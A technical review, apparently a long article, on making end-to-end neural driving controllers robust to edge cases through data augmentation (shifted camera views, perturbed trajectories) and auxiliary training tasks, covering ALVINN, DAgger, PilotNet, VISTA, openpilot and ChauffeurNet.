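# Data augmentation and auxiliary tasks for making end-to-end driving controllers robust to edge cases

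## End-to-end driving controllers and the situations their training data lacks

An end-to-end driving controller is a neural network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, traces the idea to ALVINN, a small network from 1989 that steered a vehicle using camera and laser images. Such controllers learn mostly from recordings of ordinary driving, which rarely show flooded streets or cars sliding towards a ditch. Rare situations like these, with few or no examples in the training data, are called edge cases. Two families of methods aim to make controllers more robust in edge cases. Data augmentation adds altered or synthetic examples to the training data. Auxiliary tasks are extra predictions, such as the distance to each visible surface, that the network learns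 alongside driving.

The network's inputs vary. In their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) list camera images, radar, LiDAR (laser range measurements), the car's own motion, detailed maps and route commands. The route command matters because the same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on where the car is going. Some networks output steering and throttle, but most research systems now output a trajectory, which is a series of waypoints for the car to reach over the next few seconds. A conventional controller then follows the trajectory. Trajectories are useful in practice because a program can check them for collisions, or for points outside the drivable area, before the car moves.

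A modular system divides driving into stages that engineers build separately. Kapse lists five: sensing, perception (finding objects and lanes), prediction of what other road users will do, planning, and control. Engineers can inspect the output of each stage, so when the car does something wrong, they have a fair chance of finding the stage at fault. Its weak points are the handovers between stages. Perception may pass on only a box and a class label for each object, dropping context that the planner needed, and a misclassified traffic light can lead to a wrong plan. Training an end-to-end system uses errors in the final path to adjust the whole network, including the layers that process pixels. The two designs now overlap, since many current end-to-end systems keep internal maps of the road or lists of objects. Guan and colleagues still count these systems as end-to-end as long as training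 couples those parts to the final driving output.

Most end-to-end controllers learn by imitating an expert driver. The expert is usually a human, though in simulator research it is often a program with access to the exact state of the simulated world. Developers record what the sensors register at each moment and what the expert does, then train a network on these pairs by adjusting its weights to reduce the difference between its actions and the expert's. This method, called behaviour cloning, is the simplest form of imitation learning and a standard use of supervised learning. It needs no trial and error in traffic, and driving logs are plentiful.

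However, supervised learning assumes that the situations met in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. This is often reasonable when labelling photographs, because a wrong label on one picture does not affect the next, but a wrong steering command changes what the camera records afterwards.

### How small errors compound

A controller trained on recordings of a careful driver who keeps to the middle of the lane might steer slightly too little on a gentle bend. If the car ends up 20 centimetres to the right of anywhere the driver went, the lane markings appear at an angle that is rare in the training data. The network is less reliable on this view, so its next command is more likely to be wrong, and by a larger amount. The car then moves further out, and the view becomes even less like the training data. Within a few seconds the car may be on the shoulder. The recordings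 contain no example of steering back from there, because the driver never drifted that far.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this effect can make the cost of imitation grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as a bound:

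J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π is the learned controller, π* is the expert, and J is the total cost of a drive of T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the controller picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. If the controller instead achieves the error rate ε on the situations it encounters itself, the extra cost is only of order Tε.

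Suppose a controller errs once in a thousand steps (ε = 0.001) and drives for one minute at ten steps a second (T = 600). Then T²ε is 360 and Tε is 0.6. If each bad step counts as 1, the first figure is more than half of the steps in the minute, and the second is less than one step.

Such an accurate controller could have an expected loss of 360 steps because the error rate is an average over the whole drive. An average of 0.001 over 600 steps is compatible with a 60% chance of error at the first step and no errors after that. If the car can never recover from that first error, it loses all 600 steps with probability 0.6, for an expected loss of 360. If the same error rate is spread evenly, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at every step and still no recovery, the expected loss is about 149 steps. Both T²ε and Tε are worst-case bounds, and a real car drifts back into place after most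 small errors, so neither is a forecast of how a given controller will drive. But the gap between them means that a low error rate on the expert's recordings guarantees very little by itself.

The full linear bound is uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares a series of drives in which the expert takes over from the learner one step earlier each time. Each of these T changes matters only when learner and expert disagree, and then it adds at most u to the total cost. The figure of 0.6 assumes u = 1. If the expert needs two seconds to undo a mistake, u is about 20 and the bound rises to 12. If the mistake puts the car through a guard rail, no expert can undo it, so u is as large as the number of steps left in the drive and the bound returns to 360. Training on the situations the learner itself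 gets into therefore helps most with errors that a good driver could still correct.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm for getting that kind of training data. It trains a first controller on the expert's recordings. That controller then drives, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation it gets into. These new pairs are added to the old ones, the next controller trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. The researchers tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. Plain imitation did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly identical and the controller learned nothing about recovery from them. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. The method is awkward on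 public roads because a half-trained controller has to drive while an expert labels its mistakes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that access to an expert during training can be costly or infeasible. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a variant, SafeDAgger, that calls on the expert only when the risk is high.

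Foster and colleagues later proved that plain imitation of a deterministic expert can reach a cost that grows only linearly with T, under three conditions. The network must be trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The same controller must be used at every time step, and the class of possible controllers must contain the expert. The last condition is demanding for driving, because a human may act on a glance or a sound that the car's sensors never register.

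Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic result. The older bounds depend on how often the learner picks exactly the expert's action. That makes sense for a key press, but a predicted steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly. For continuous actions, they constructed problems in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though disturbances in the system die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly. The construction uses two systems that the demonstrations do not contain enough information to distinguish. Any smooth, deterministic controller that imitates the expert well makes at least one of the two unstable. They also proved that errors compound only to a limited extent under plain behaviour cloning if the expert keeps the system stable and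 its trajectories are sufficiently spread out over the possible states.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations, so that the recordings included small deviations and the expert's corrections. They proved that this prevents errors from compounding exponentially without querying the expert again. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, strong enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that query the expert repeatedly.

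These proofs are the best theoretical argument for artificially widening the training data, even though nobody would ask a human driver to swerve at random in traffic. They do not cover augmentation fully, because a real expert makes the corrections in the noise experiments, whereas someone has to invent the correction for a synthetic departure.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The quadratic bound also matters for testing a controller. In an open-loop test, researchers feed the controller a recording and compare its output with the driver's actions. This measures something close to ε, the error on the expert's situations, so it can miss the failure that the bound describes. Errors can accumulate only in a closed-loop test, where the controller's own actions determine what it sees next.

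Open-loop scores also penalise good manoeuvres that differ from the recorded driver's, such as passing a parked van slightly earlier. Guan and colleagues also warn that these scores may reward shortcuts based on the car's own motion. On an uneventful road, a network that knows the current speed can come close to the recorded path by extending the car's present movement. Open-loop tests remain popular because they need few resources and are easy to repeat.

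Closed-loop simulation takes more computing time, its results vary from run to run, and simulated images and traffic differ from real ones, a difference called the domain gap. Much closed-loop research uses CARLA, a driving simulator with virtual towns, sensors and traffic. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) describes it as the field's de facto standard. Some benchmarks fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. NAVSIM, for example, uses real sensor logs and scores the controller's plan in a simulation where other traffic does not react to the controlled car.

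### Recovery states and novel scenes

A car can reach an unfamiliar situation through its own compounding errors or while driving faultlessly. In a recovery state, the scene is familiar but the car is badly placed, such as half a metre too far left in an ordinary lane or pointing at the kerb. In a novel scene, the content is unfamiliar, such as a flooded road or an officer directing traffic by hand, though the car may be exactly where it should be. Xu and colleagues list these problems as separate limits of imitation learning. They use "covariate shift" (a form of distribution shift) for the states that a controller's own errors lead to, and the long tail of driving data for the shortage of rare but critical events.

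Recovery states and novel scenes need different remedies. For most recovery states, the right action is easy to work out, since the car should return smoothly to its lane, and a developer can often produce the matching image by shifting an ordinary one. Novel scenes are harder because a developer has to think of the scene, create convincing sensor data for it, and decide what a good driver would do.

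Gerstenecker and colleagues measured how much novel scenes reduce driving performance by building 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same stretch of road, starting point and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other changes a single element, for example by replacing a crossing pedestrian with an animal. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. Even SimLingo, a controller built on a vision-language model that did well on the familiar routes, dropped from 79.3% to 55.0%. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal state, which the researchers had extended to handle the new scenes, fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the changed routes were drivable.

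The worst losses came in scenarios where the correct response was itself unusual. In one, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the car has to stop and wait. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score there (a combination of driving score and success rate). Failed detection cannot explain the drop, because this planner receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute it to overfitting to the object sizes and locations in the training data. Improving perception may therefore not prevent such failures, since a controller can drive into an obstacle despite having nearly perfect information about it. In another scenario, a wall stands across the road, and in four cases out of five it has a picture of a road printed on it. The scores of the four strongest models fell from nearly perfect to zero.

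The two kinds of edge case can also overlap, because a poor response to a novel scene can easily leave a car in a recovery state. In one of the wall tests, SimLingo did react to the obstacle by changing lanes, but it crashed.

The literature uses "off-road" in two senses. In tests of street driving, it means a road departure, a fault in which the car has left the paved road or its lane. For vehicles meant to drive on unpaved ground without lanes, it describes the terrain where they normally operate. The two problems have little in common, because after a road departure the controller has a lane to return to, while on off-road terrain it has to judge which ground will support the vehicle.

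### Adding examples and adding tasks

Data augmentation adds examples of situations that the recordings lack. Xu and colleagues name changes of camera viewpoint, perturbations of the recorded trajectory, and synthetic counterfactuals among the types in use. Synthetic counterfactuals are scenes in which something happens that did not happen in the recording. Every added example needs both an observation and a correct action. The recorded action is still correct if a developer only darkens an image, but not if the alteration moves the car half a metre to the right, because the driver who went straight ahead in the original would now have steered left. A pseudo-expert is a program that supplies the correct driving action for a synthetic situation no human drove.

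Augmentation can go wrong in two obvious ways. The synthetic image may contain artefacts, and the network may learn to respond to them instead of to the car's position. Also, if the pseudo-expert drives badly, the network learns to drive badly too.

Auxiliary tasks leave the set of situations as it is and ask the network for more outputs in each of them. Two common ones are semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel or map cell with a class such as road, vehicle or pedestrian, and depth prediction, which estimates the distance to the surface seen at each pixel. Training then minimises a joint loss:

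L = L_drive + Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ

L is the total error that training is meant to reduce. L_drive measures how far the controller's path or commands are from the expert's. Each Lᵢ measures the error on auxiliary task i, such as the gap between predicted and true depth. The weight λᵢ is a positive number, usually chosen by the developers, that sets how much task i counts relative to driving. Σᵢ adds up the weighted errors of all the auxiliary tasks, so setting every λᵢ to zero would leave only imitation of the expert.

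The tasks share most of the network's layers, so correcting an error in predicted depth during training also changes the internal features used for driving. Guan and colleagues attribute the benefit to the density of the training signal. A recorded path of eight waypoints gives the network 16 numbers to match, while a segmentation map for an image of 640 by 480 pixels gives it 307,200 labels. A network that can label pedestrians also has at least some internal feature that responds to them. Weighting the auxiliary tasks too heavily can produce features that suit the labelling of trees and clouds at the expense of steering. After training, developers can remove the auxiliary outputs to save computation in the car, or keep them for debugging and safety checks.

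An auxiliary task adds no examples of a car steering back into its lane, so it does not directly address compounding error. It may help more with novel scenes, where better features might carry over to unfamiliar content. Augmentation can address either kind of edge case, depending on what the developer synthesises. Xu and colleagues regard imitation learning, even with such additions, as a good starting point for a controller but not enough to guarantee safety under distribution shift.

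Both methods are well established. Guan and colleagues call auxiliary tasks "one of the main reasons modern systems work", and they include perturbation training among the ways current systems learn to recover. Of the 20 entries in their table of representative systems and benchmarks, six list auxiliary losses or multi-task training as part of the training signal. Only the entry for ChauffeurNet, a 2019 planner that also trained on synthetic road departures and collisions, lists both methods. The table's short descriptions almost certainly understate the use of auxiliary tasks. TransFuser, for example, predicts depth and segmentation while learning to drive, but its entry lists only imitation with sensor fusion.

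## Shifted camera images: from ALVINN and PilotNet to openpilot

Developers have synthesised recovery states since the first end-to-end controllers. Pomerleau (1989) trained the network in *ALVINN* entirely on computer-drawn roads. He reasoned that real recordings would have to cover many road conditions and would all have to be collected again if the camera angle changed. He made 1,200 pictures by randomly varying nearly 200 parameters of a road generator. These included the vehicle's position relative to the road centre and the direction of the road, so some pictures showed the view from a badly placed vehicle. The program could also compute the correct output for each picture, which was the curve that would bring the vehicle to the road centre about seven metres ahead.

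A drawn road looked much like a real one at ALVINN's resolution of 30 by 32 pixels. The network steered Carnegie Mellon University's test van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. Pomerleau was considering training the network on real images while a person drove, and warned that it would then also need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

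Pomerleau solved this in a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, in which he gave up the drawn roads. Generating them took about six hours of computing, and networks trained on gentle drawn curves failed on sharper real ones. Multi-lane roads would also have needed a far more complicated generator. In the new scheme, the network learned from the van's camera while a person drove. Software made 14 copies of each image, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres up to 1.75 metres. It moved nearby pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective right, and it changed the driver's steering direction to suit each copy. The copies were shifted sideways but not rotated.

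A long straight road caused another problem, because a network trained on hundreds of similar images in a row would lose its ability to take bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 images and replaced 15 in each training cycle, ten that the network handled best and five chosen at random. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau's networks steered the van for up to half a mile on a dirt track, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, though he trained a separate one for each.

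### PilotNet's cameras and flat ground

NVIDIA later used the same method with larger networks and much more data. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a system, later named PilotNet, that turned the image from one front camera into a steering command. During data collection, the car carried three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded real views from two off-centre positions, and software generated all other shifts, and all rotations, from the nearest camera's image.

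An exact change of viewpoint requires the distance to everything in the picture, which the researchers did not have, so they assumed that every point below the horizon lay on flat ground and every point above it was infinitely far away. A pixel's distance then follows from its height in the image, and geometry gives its position in the new view. The road surface is roughly right, but anything that stands up from the ground, such as a pole, a tree or another car, is distorted. Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2016 that these distortions "don't pose a big problem for network training", but NVIDIA's team later had to revise that view. In the 2016 work, they drew the size of each shift and rotation at random, with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers.

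### The corrected steering label

NVIDIA's rule for relabelling shifted images was that the car should return to the desired position and direction in two seconds. PilotNet expressed steering as curvature, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero on a straight line. Suppose a car is a distance y from the lane centre, points along the lane, and covers a distance d in the two seconds. If it follows a gentle arc of curvature κ, it moves sideways by about κd²/2. Setting this equal to y gives

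κ ≈ 2y/d²

At 15 metres per second, d is 30 metres. For a car half a metre off centre, the added curvature is 2 × 0.5 / 900, or about 0.0011 per metre, equivalent to a turning radius of 900 metres. The program adds this curvature to the driver's recorded curvature, signed to steer the car back towards the centre. At 7.5 metres per second, the car covers 15 metres in two seconds, so the same offset needs four times as much added curvature.

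If the car also has a heading error of ψ radians, it would drift sideways by about ψd over the two seconds, so the correction becomes 2(y + ψd)/d². At 15 metres per second, a heading error of only two degrees with no initial offset requires a correction of about 0.0023 per metre, twice the correction for the half-metre offset.

A single arc brings the car to the lane centre but leaves it pointing slightly across the lane, by about two degrees in the half-metre example. In practice the controller issues a new command with every image. If it followed the formula exactly each time, the car would approach more slowly, because each command would allow another two seconds for the return. The calculated offset is about 25 centimetres after two seconds and 3 centimetres after four, with almost no overshoot. The rule therefore sets how firmly the car steers back, but doesn't ensure that it reaches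 the centre in two seconds.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes NVIDIA's test of an early network on a small wheeled robot. The team had trained the network with sideways shifts but no rotations, and the robot followed a path for a few tens of metres before drifting off. After the team added rotated images with matching steering corrections, the robot stayed on the path. The network had learned to recover only from the kind of displacement in its training data, and a car that drifts sideways almost always ends up at an angle as well.

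Later versions of PilotNet output a path instead of a steering command, which simplified the label. *Learning to Boost Robustness for Autonomous Driving* (Firner, 2019) describes the procedure: start with good driving, transform the image so that it appears to be taken from a "bad" spot, and keep the coordinates of the good path as the target. The developer no longer has to choose a steering correction, because a conventional controller computes the steering needed to reach the path.

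### PilotNet on the road

By late March 2016, NVIDIA had collected about 72 hours of driving, most of the road data in central New Jersey. The researchers kept only the parts in which the driver stayed in a lane, took ten images per second, and included extra images of bends so that the network would not simply learn to go straight. They first tested it on three hours of recorded routes, using the same viewpoint transformation to produce the images that the network's own steering would have led to. Whenever the simulated car was more than a metre off centre, the program counted an intervention and put it back. The measure of success was "autonomy":

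autonomy = (1 − 6N/T) × 100

N is the number of interventions, T is the length of the test in seconds, and 6 is the assumed number of seconds a human would need to take over, re-centre the car and hand back control. Ten interventions in ten minutes give 90%.

On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. It also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without an intervention. These results were impressive for a network with 250,000 parameters, but the percentage is a lenient measure, since 98% on the simulator's scale corresponds to one intervention every five minutes.

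By mid-2020, PilotNet could steer for an average of about 500 kilometres on highways before a human had to take over, compared with about 10 kilometres for early versions. The team excluded places where highways split or merge. They had also collected far more data, changed the network and improved the controller, so the fifty-fold gain is only weak evidence of how much shifted images helped.

### Learning to recover without a label

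A developer chose the two-second rule and could as easily have picked one second or four. *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation* (Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for such a rule. Its simulator, VISTA, lets a virtual car drive through recordings of real roads and learn by trial and error which steering keeps it in its lane.

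At each step, the network outputs a curvature, and VISTA calculates where the virtual car would be a moment later. It then finds the nearest image from the human's drive and calculates how far the virtual car is from where that image was taken. A separate network estimates the distance to the surface at each pixel, so VISTA does not have to assume flat ground. VISTA uses these distances to place the pixels in three-dimensional space, then projects them into a camera at the virtual car's position. The original images cover a wider angle than the network receives, which leaves some room for the virtual camera to turn, and VISTA fills any remaining gaps by blending neighbouring pixels. It can simulate sideways shifts of up to 1.5 metres and rotations of up to 15 degrees.

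Training used reinforcement learning, in which a network is rewarded for good outcomes instead of being shown correct answers. The virtual car earned a reward of 1 for each step, and the drive ended when it was more than a metre from the human driver's path. For each image, the network assigned probabilities to a range of steering values, and the program used them to pick one at random. After each drive, training made the chosen actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them, so steering that led to long drives became more common. The network never received the human driver's steering commands. Training ended once the network had driven 10 kilometres without leaving the lane, which took about 1.5 million iterations on average.

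Amini and colleagues then tested the network in a full-size Toyota Prius at 20 kilometres per hour. The test roads were rural, absent from the training data, and without clear lanes or edges. They compared it with three controllers that had learned by imitation, all of them trained with shifted views as well:

| Controller | Training data | Road result |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA | Re-rendered real drives, no steering labels | No interventions in more than 10 km |
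| Imitation on real images | Real images with human steering | Best of the three baselines |
| Imitation with domain adaptation | CARLA steering labels, both real and simulated images | One intervention every 700 m |
| Imitation with domain randomisation | CARLA images with varied weather, sun and colours | One intervention every 220 m |

Controllers trained only in CARLA, without either of these techniques for narrowing the domain gap, did not transfer to the real car at all. Shifted views improved every baseline on the road, which supports the basic idea behind ALVINN and PilotNet.

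In a separate recovery test, the researchers started the car far off centre or at a sharp angle, at 15 places on the track. A run counted as a recovery if the car returned to the middle of its lane within five seconds. On average, VISTA's controller recovered more than twice as often as the best baseline, which was trained by imitation on real images. Its lead was smaller for sideways offsets, at about 30%. All the controllers did worse on rotations, which is consistent with heading errors needing larger corrections.

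This is unusually direct evidence, because the researchers put a real car into the recovery states the method is meant to handle. But VISTA differs from the imitation baseline both in rendering views with estimated depth and in learning from rewards, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The tests also involved only steering, at low speed, on just over three kilometres of track.

### Artefacts as a shortcut

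Shifting a camera image in software can distort it in ways that reveal how far it was shifted. If every pole leans to one side whenever the virtual car is to the right of the recorded path, a network can predict the correct steering label from the poles without using the road. This shortcut works throughout training but fails in a real car, where the camera produces no such distortion.

NVIDIA's team discovered the problem in mid-2019, when PilotNet's simulated results were still improving but its driving on real roads was becoming less stable. In the simulator, networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes whenever the human driver in the recording had changed lanes. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that the networks were following the path with the least distortion, which is by construction the path the human drove. This worked in the simulator because it used the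 same transformation as the training data. The effect appeared even on artificial images of perfectly flat ground, so pixel-level traces too faint for a person to notice were apparently enough to cause it.

To measure the problem, the team drove the same stretch of highway twice, once close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right. They then ran the network in the simulator on each recording. A network that steers by the road should follow the same line in both runs, while one that relies on artefacts is pulled towards the human's path. If the human was a distance h from the centre on either side, and the network's average positions were y_L and y_R, the score simplifies to

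|y_L − y_R| / 2h × 100%

If the human was one metre off in both runs, a network that ends up half a metre to the left in one and half a metre to the right in the other scores 50%. Networks trained to follow the human's path often scored above 50%.

To fix this, human labellers marked the edges of the lane, and the centre line between them replaced the human driver's path as the training target. Professional drivers typically wander about 20 centimetres from the centre, so the least distorted view no longer matched the correct position. Scores fell below 5%, and the cars drove well again. The team also chose at random among several cameras, whose different positions produce different distortions for the same displacement. However, the fix brought back much of the manual labelling, even though Firner had presented learning from human driving "with minimal hand-labeling" as one of PilotNet's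 main ideas.

VISTA's networks could have learned the same shortcut, because VISTA treats the human's path as the lane centre and rewards the car for staying near it. They drove a real car successfully, which suggests that they did not rely heavily on artefacts, but Amini and colleagues did not report a test like NVIDIA's.

### From reprojection to a learned simulator

comma.ai makes openpilot, driver-assistance software for ordinary cars. According to its release post *openpilot 0.11*, the company began shipping driving models trained end to end, without reference to lane lines, in 2021. These models trained "on-policy", meaning their own commands determined which images they received next. This resembles DAgger, except that a program supplies the corrections instead of a human expert. comma.ai's early simulator was reprojective. Like PilotNet's and VISTA's, it moved the pixels of recorded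 images to a new viewpoint.

Comma.ai's engineers encountered the shortcut too. Some of their models did well in simulated tests, but in a real car they always predicted that the car was already on the ideal path, and never corrected a mistake. A model that had learned to judge displacement from artefacts would behave this way, because an image without artefacts would indicate no displacement. The engineers thought an artefact-free simulator would be extremely hard to build. They first tried to train internal features that kept the information needed to plan a path and dropped any trace of the simulator.

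Their next remedy was to replace the simulator. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained driving policies in two simulators, one reprojective and one learned. The learned simulator is a world model, a neural network that generates the next camera images from earlier ones and the car's movement. It needs no explicit assumption about flat roads or the depth of each pixel. Comma.ai also expected the learned simulator's artefacts to be less predictable, which would make it harder for a policy to infer the car's displacement from them.

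The simulator still needs a standard for good driving. In a post that accompanies the paper and is also titled *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, comma.ai describes "future anchoring", which gives the world model images from later in the recording as well as earlier ones. The generated video then has to end where the real drive did, so a car that starts out of position has to steer back. In the examples, the generated video completes a lane change or turns a traffic light green to match the recorded future. The world model also acts as the pseudo-expert that supplies the path back. Previously, a conventional optimisation program calculated that path, in a more elaborate version of NVIDIA's two-second rule.

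This approach reached drivers in 2025 with *openpilot 0.10*, whose release post describes a completely new training architecture. Comma.ai aimed to preserve the reliability of the previous models and told users that the release should feel familiar. End-to-end speed control remained in an "Experimental" mode. The next major version, 0.11, was the first that the company described as fully trained in a learned simulation. An outside overview, *comma.ai openpilot*, dates version 0.11 to 17 March 2026 and reports that the software has more than 20,000 users and has driven more than 300 million miles.

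Comma.ai says the policies in the 2025 paper show "great performance in the real world". That is the developer's own judgement, and the mileage only weakly supports it, since drivers must have covered most of those miles with earlier versions. VISTA's recovery test, though small, is better evidence of how well a controller returns from a bad position.

### The limits of a moved viewpoint

The reprojective methods all work only close to the recorded drive. ALVINN's largest shift was 1.75 metres and VISTA's is 1.5 metres, while PilotNet's simulator returns the car to the middle of the road when it strays too far for the transformation to work. More recent techniques extend this range but don't remove the limit. In presenting its own generative simulator, Waymo (2026) notes that purely reconstructive methods such as 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene in three dimensions, break down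 visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one.

For novel scenes, how far an image is shifted matters less than what it shows, and a shifted image shows the same objects, weather and light as the original. In January 2017, PilotNet drove visitors around a closed course at a trade show in Las Vegas. NVIDIA's team had trained it on recordings made on the course during an unusually rainy spell, and its driving got worse when the sun came out. When the organisers changed the fences and banners around the track, the car failed to stay in its lanes. More recordings from the site fixed both problems, but shifting the old images could not have added the new banners to the training data.

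Other road users also don't react to the shifted car. If a reprojective simulator moves the car towards a vehicle in the next lane, that vehicle doesn't brake or swerve in response, because the recording contains only what it did when the car was somewhere else. Amini and colleagues left changing the behaviour of other cars and pedestrians to future work. Comma.ai's world model can generate movement that simple reprojection cannot, but future anchoring ties it to events in the recording. For a crash that the human driver never came close to, the recording has no future for the model to return to, so a developer has to invent both the crash and the right response.

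## Invented road departures and collisions: ChauffeurNet

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a driving network that researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, trained on recorded drives, on altered versions in which the car sometimes leaves the road or hits something, and on two auxiliary tasks. This was probably the first large driving network to combine data augmentation with auxiliary tasks. The researchers had about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of non-stop driving, but a network that only copied the expert got stuck behind parked cars or ran into them. More recordings were unlikely to help much because, as Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) points out, nobody wants expert drivers to climb kerbs to show a neural network how to recover.

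### A drawn map instead of camera images

ChauffeurNet's input is a map seen from above, not camera images. A separate perception system finds vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians with lasers and cameras, and software draws them on the map as boxes. The map covers 80 by 80 metres, with 64 metres ahead of the car, at 20 centimetres per pixel. Other layers show lanes, kerbs, stop signs, speed limits, traffic lights, the intended route and the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. The network uses these layers to predict ten waypoints 0.2 seconds apart, each with a heading and a speed. A conventional controller turns this two-second path into steering and acceleration.

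Training ChauffeurNet does not adjust the perception system, so it is strictly only the planning part of an end-to-end controller. Bansal and colleagues note that a similar design could still be trained all the way from sensors to controls.

The drawn map makes recovery states easy to synthesise. To produce the view from half a metre further left, software redraws the same map from there. Redrawing doesn't stretch pixels, so it avoids the distortions that misled PilotNet and openpilot when their developers shifted camera images. But the network receives only what the map can show. An officer directing traffic would appear as an ordinary pedestrian's box, and none of the layers would show that a road is flooded.

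### Perturbed paths

Each altered example starts from a recorded stretch of driving. A program randomly shifts the car's position at the midpoint by up to 0.5 metres along each axis of the map and turns the car by up to 60 degrees (π/3 radians) in either direction. It then fits a smooth path through the new midpoint, keeping the original start and end. The first half of the new path takes the car out of position, and the second half, which the network has to predict, brings it back to where the human driver actually went.

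The curve-fitting program is the pseudo-expert here. Unlike NVIDIA's rule for PilotNet, it doesn't need a fixed return time of two seconds, because the recording shows where the car should end up. The program discards paths that bend too sharply to be practical, which probably removes many of the largest rotations.

Bansal and colleagues kept perturbed paths that ran into other vehicles or off the road, because they wanted to train the network on such failures so that it would learn to avoid them. To stop it from picking up a habit of swerving, they gave each perturbed example a tenth of the weight of a real one. SimScale, a later method that renders camera images from displaced positions, discards paths that collide or leave the road.

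If the training data keeps a fitted curve that runs through a parked car, a network that imitates the curve learns to hit parked cars. The training therefore needed another signal that discourages collisions.

### Penalties for collisions and road departures

Besides waypoints, ChauffeurNet predicts the area its own car will occupy at each future step. B_k(x, y) is the predicted probability that the car covers pixel (x, y) at step k. Two penalties use this prediction:

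L_collision = (1/WH) Σₓ Σ_y B_k(x, y) · Obj_k(x, y)

L_onroad = (1/WH) Σₓ Σ_y B_k(x, y) · (1 − Road(x, y))

W and H are the width and height of the map in pixels. Obj_k is 1 at pixels another road user occupies at step k and 0 elsewhere, and Road is 1 on the road and 0 off it. The collision loss adds up the predicted overlap with other road users, and the on-road loss adds up the part of the car predicted to be off the road. If the predicted car overlaps a parked one on 25 pixels (one square metre), with a probability of 0.9 at each, the collision sum is 22.5 before division by WH.

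Training adjusts a network using the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss would change if the network's outputs changed slightly. ChauffeurNet computes B from a score z for each pixel, using the sigmoid function B = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At a pixel occupied by another vehicle, the gradient of the collision loss with respect to z is B(1 − B)/WH. An untrained network might give B = 0.5 there, for a gradient of 0.25/WH. The expert never hits anything, so a network that has learned to copy the expert might give B = 0.001, making the gradient about 250 times smaller. The penalty then has almost no influence on training, even though the network may still not have learned how to respond when a collision is close.

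Perturbed examples keep the penalty active. If the fitted path crosses a parked car, the imitation loss raises B at those pixels while the collision loss lowers it, so the gradient stays large. The on-road loss works the same way when a path crosses a kerb. Reinforcement learning would also produce collisions to learn from, but Waymo avoided it because it requires an accurate model of how other road users behave.

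A third penalty, the geometry loss, applies to any part of the predicted car that lies outside a car-width strip along the target path. The penalty does not depend on speed, so the network can brake without incurring it as long as the car stays on the path.

### Two auxiliary tasks

ChauffeurNet shares its internal features with two extra outputs. The first labels each part of the map as road or non-road. The second predicts where every other moving object will be over the next two seconds, also as a map of probabilities. Bansal and colleagues believed that features good enough for these tasks would help the network drive in new situations.

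The second task, predicting the movement of other vehicles, looks more useful. The input already contains a map with lanes and kerbs, so labelling the road probably teaches the network little that it couldn't get directly from the map. Predicting movement takes some understanding of traffic, such as whether a car is parked or waiting at a light.

### Hiding the past and switching off imitation

The car's past positions were an especially easy input for the network to misuse. During training, they come from a human driver who slows down before a stop sign, so a network can learn to stop whenever the car is already slowing, regardless of the sign. In a closed-loop test, they come from the network's own driving, so the car never begins to slow down and never stops. ChauffeurNet therefore used past-motion dropout, which removed all past positions from half of the training examples and left only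 the current one.

Later planners had the same weakness. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, note that models with access to the car's past motion do well in open-loop tests but worse in closed-loop ones. PLUTO, the planner they build on, goes further than ChauffeurNet by receiving the car's current state but never its history.

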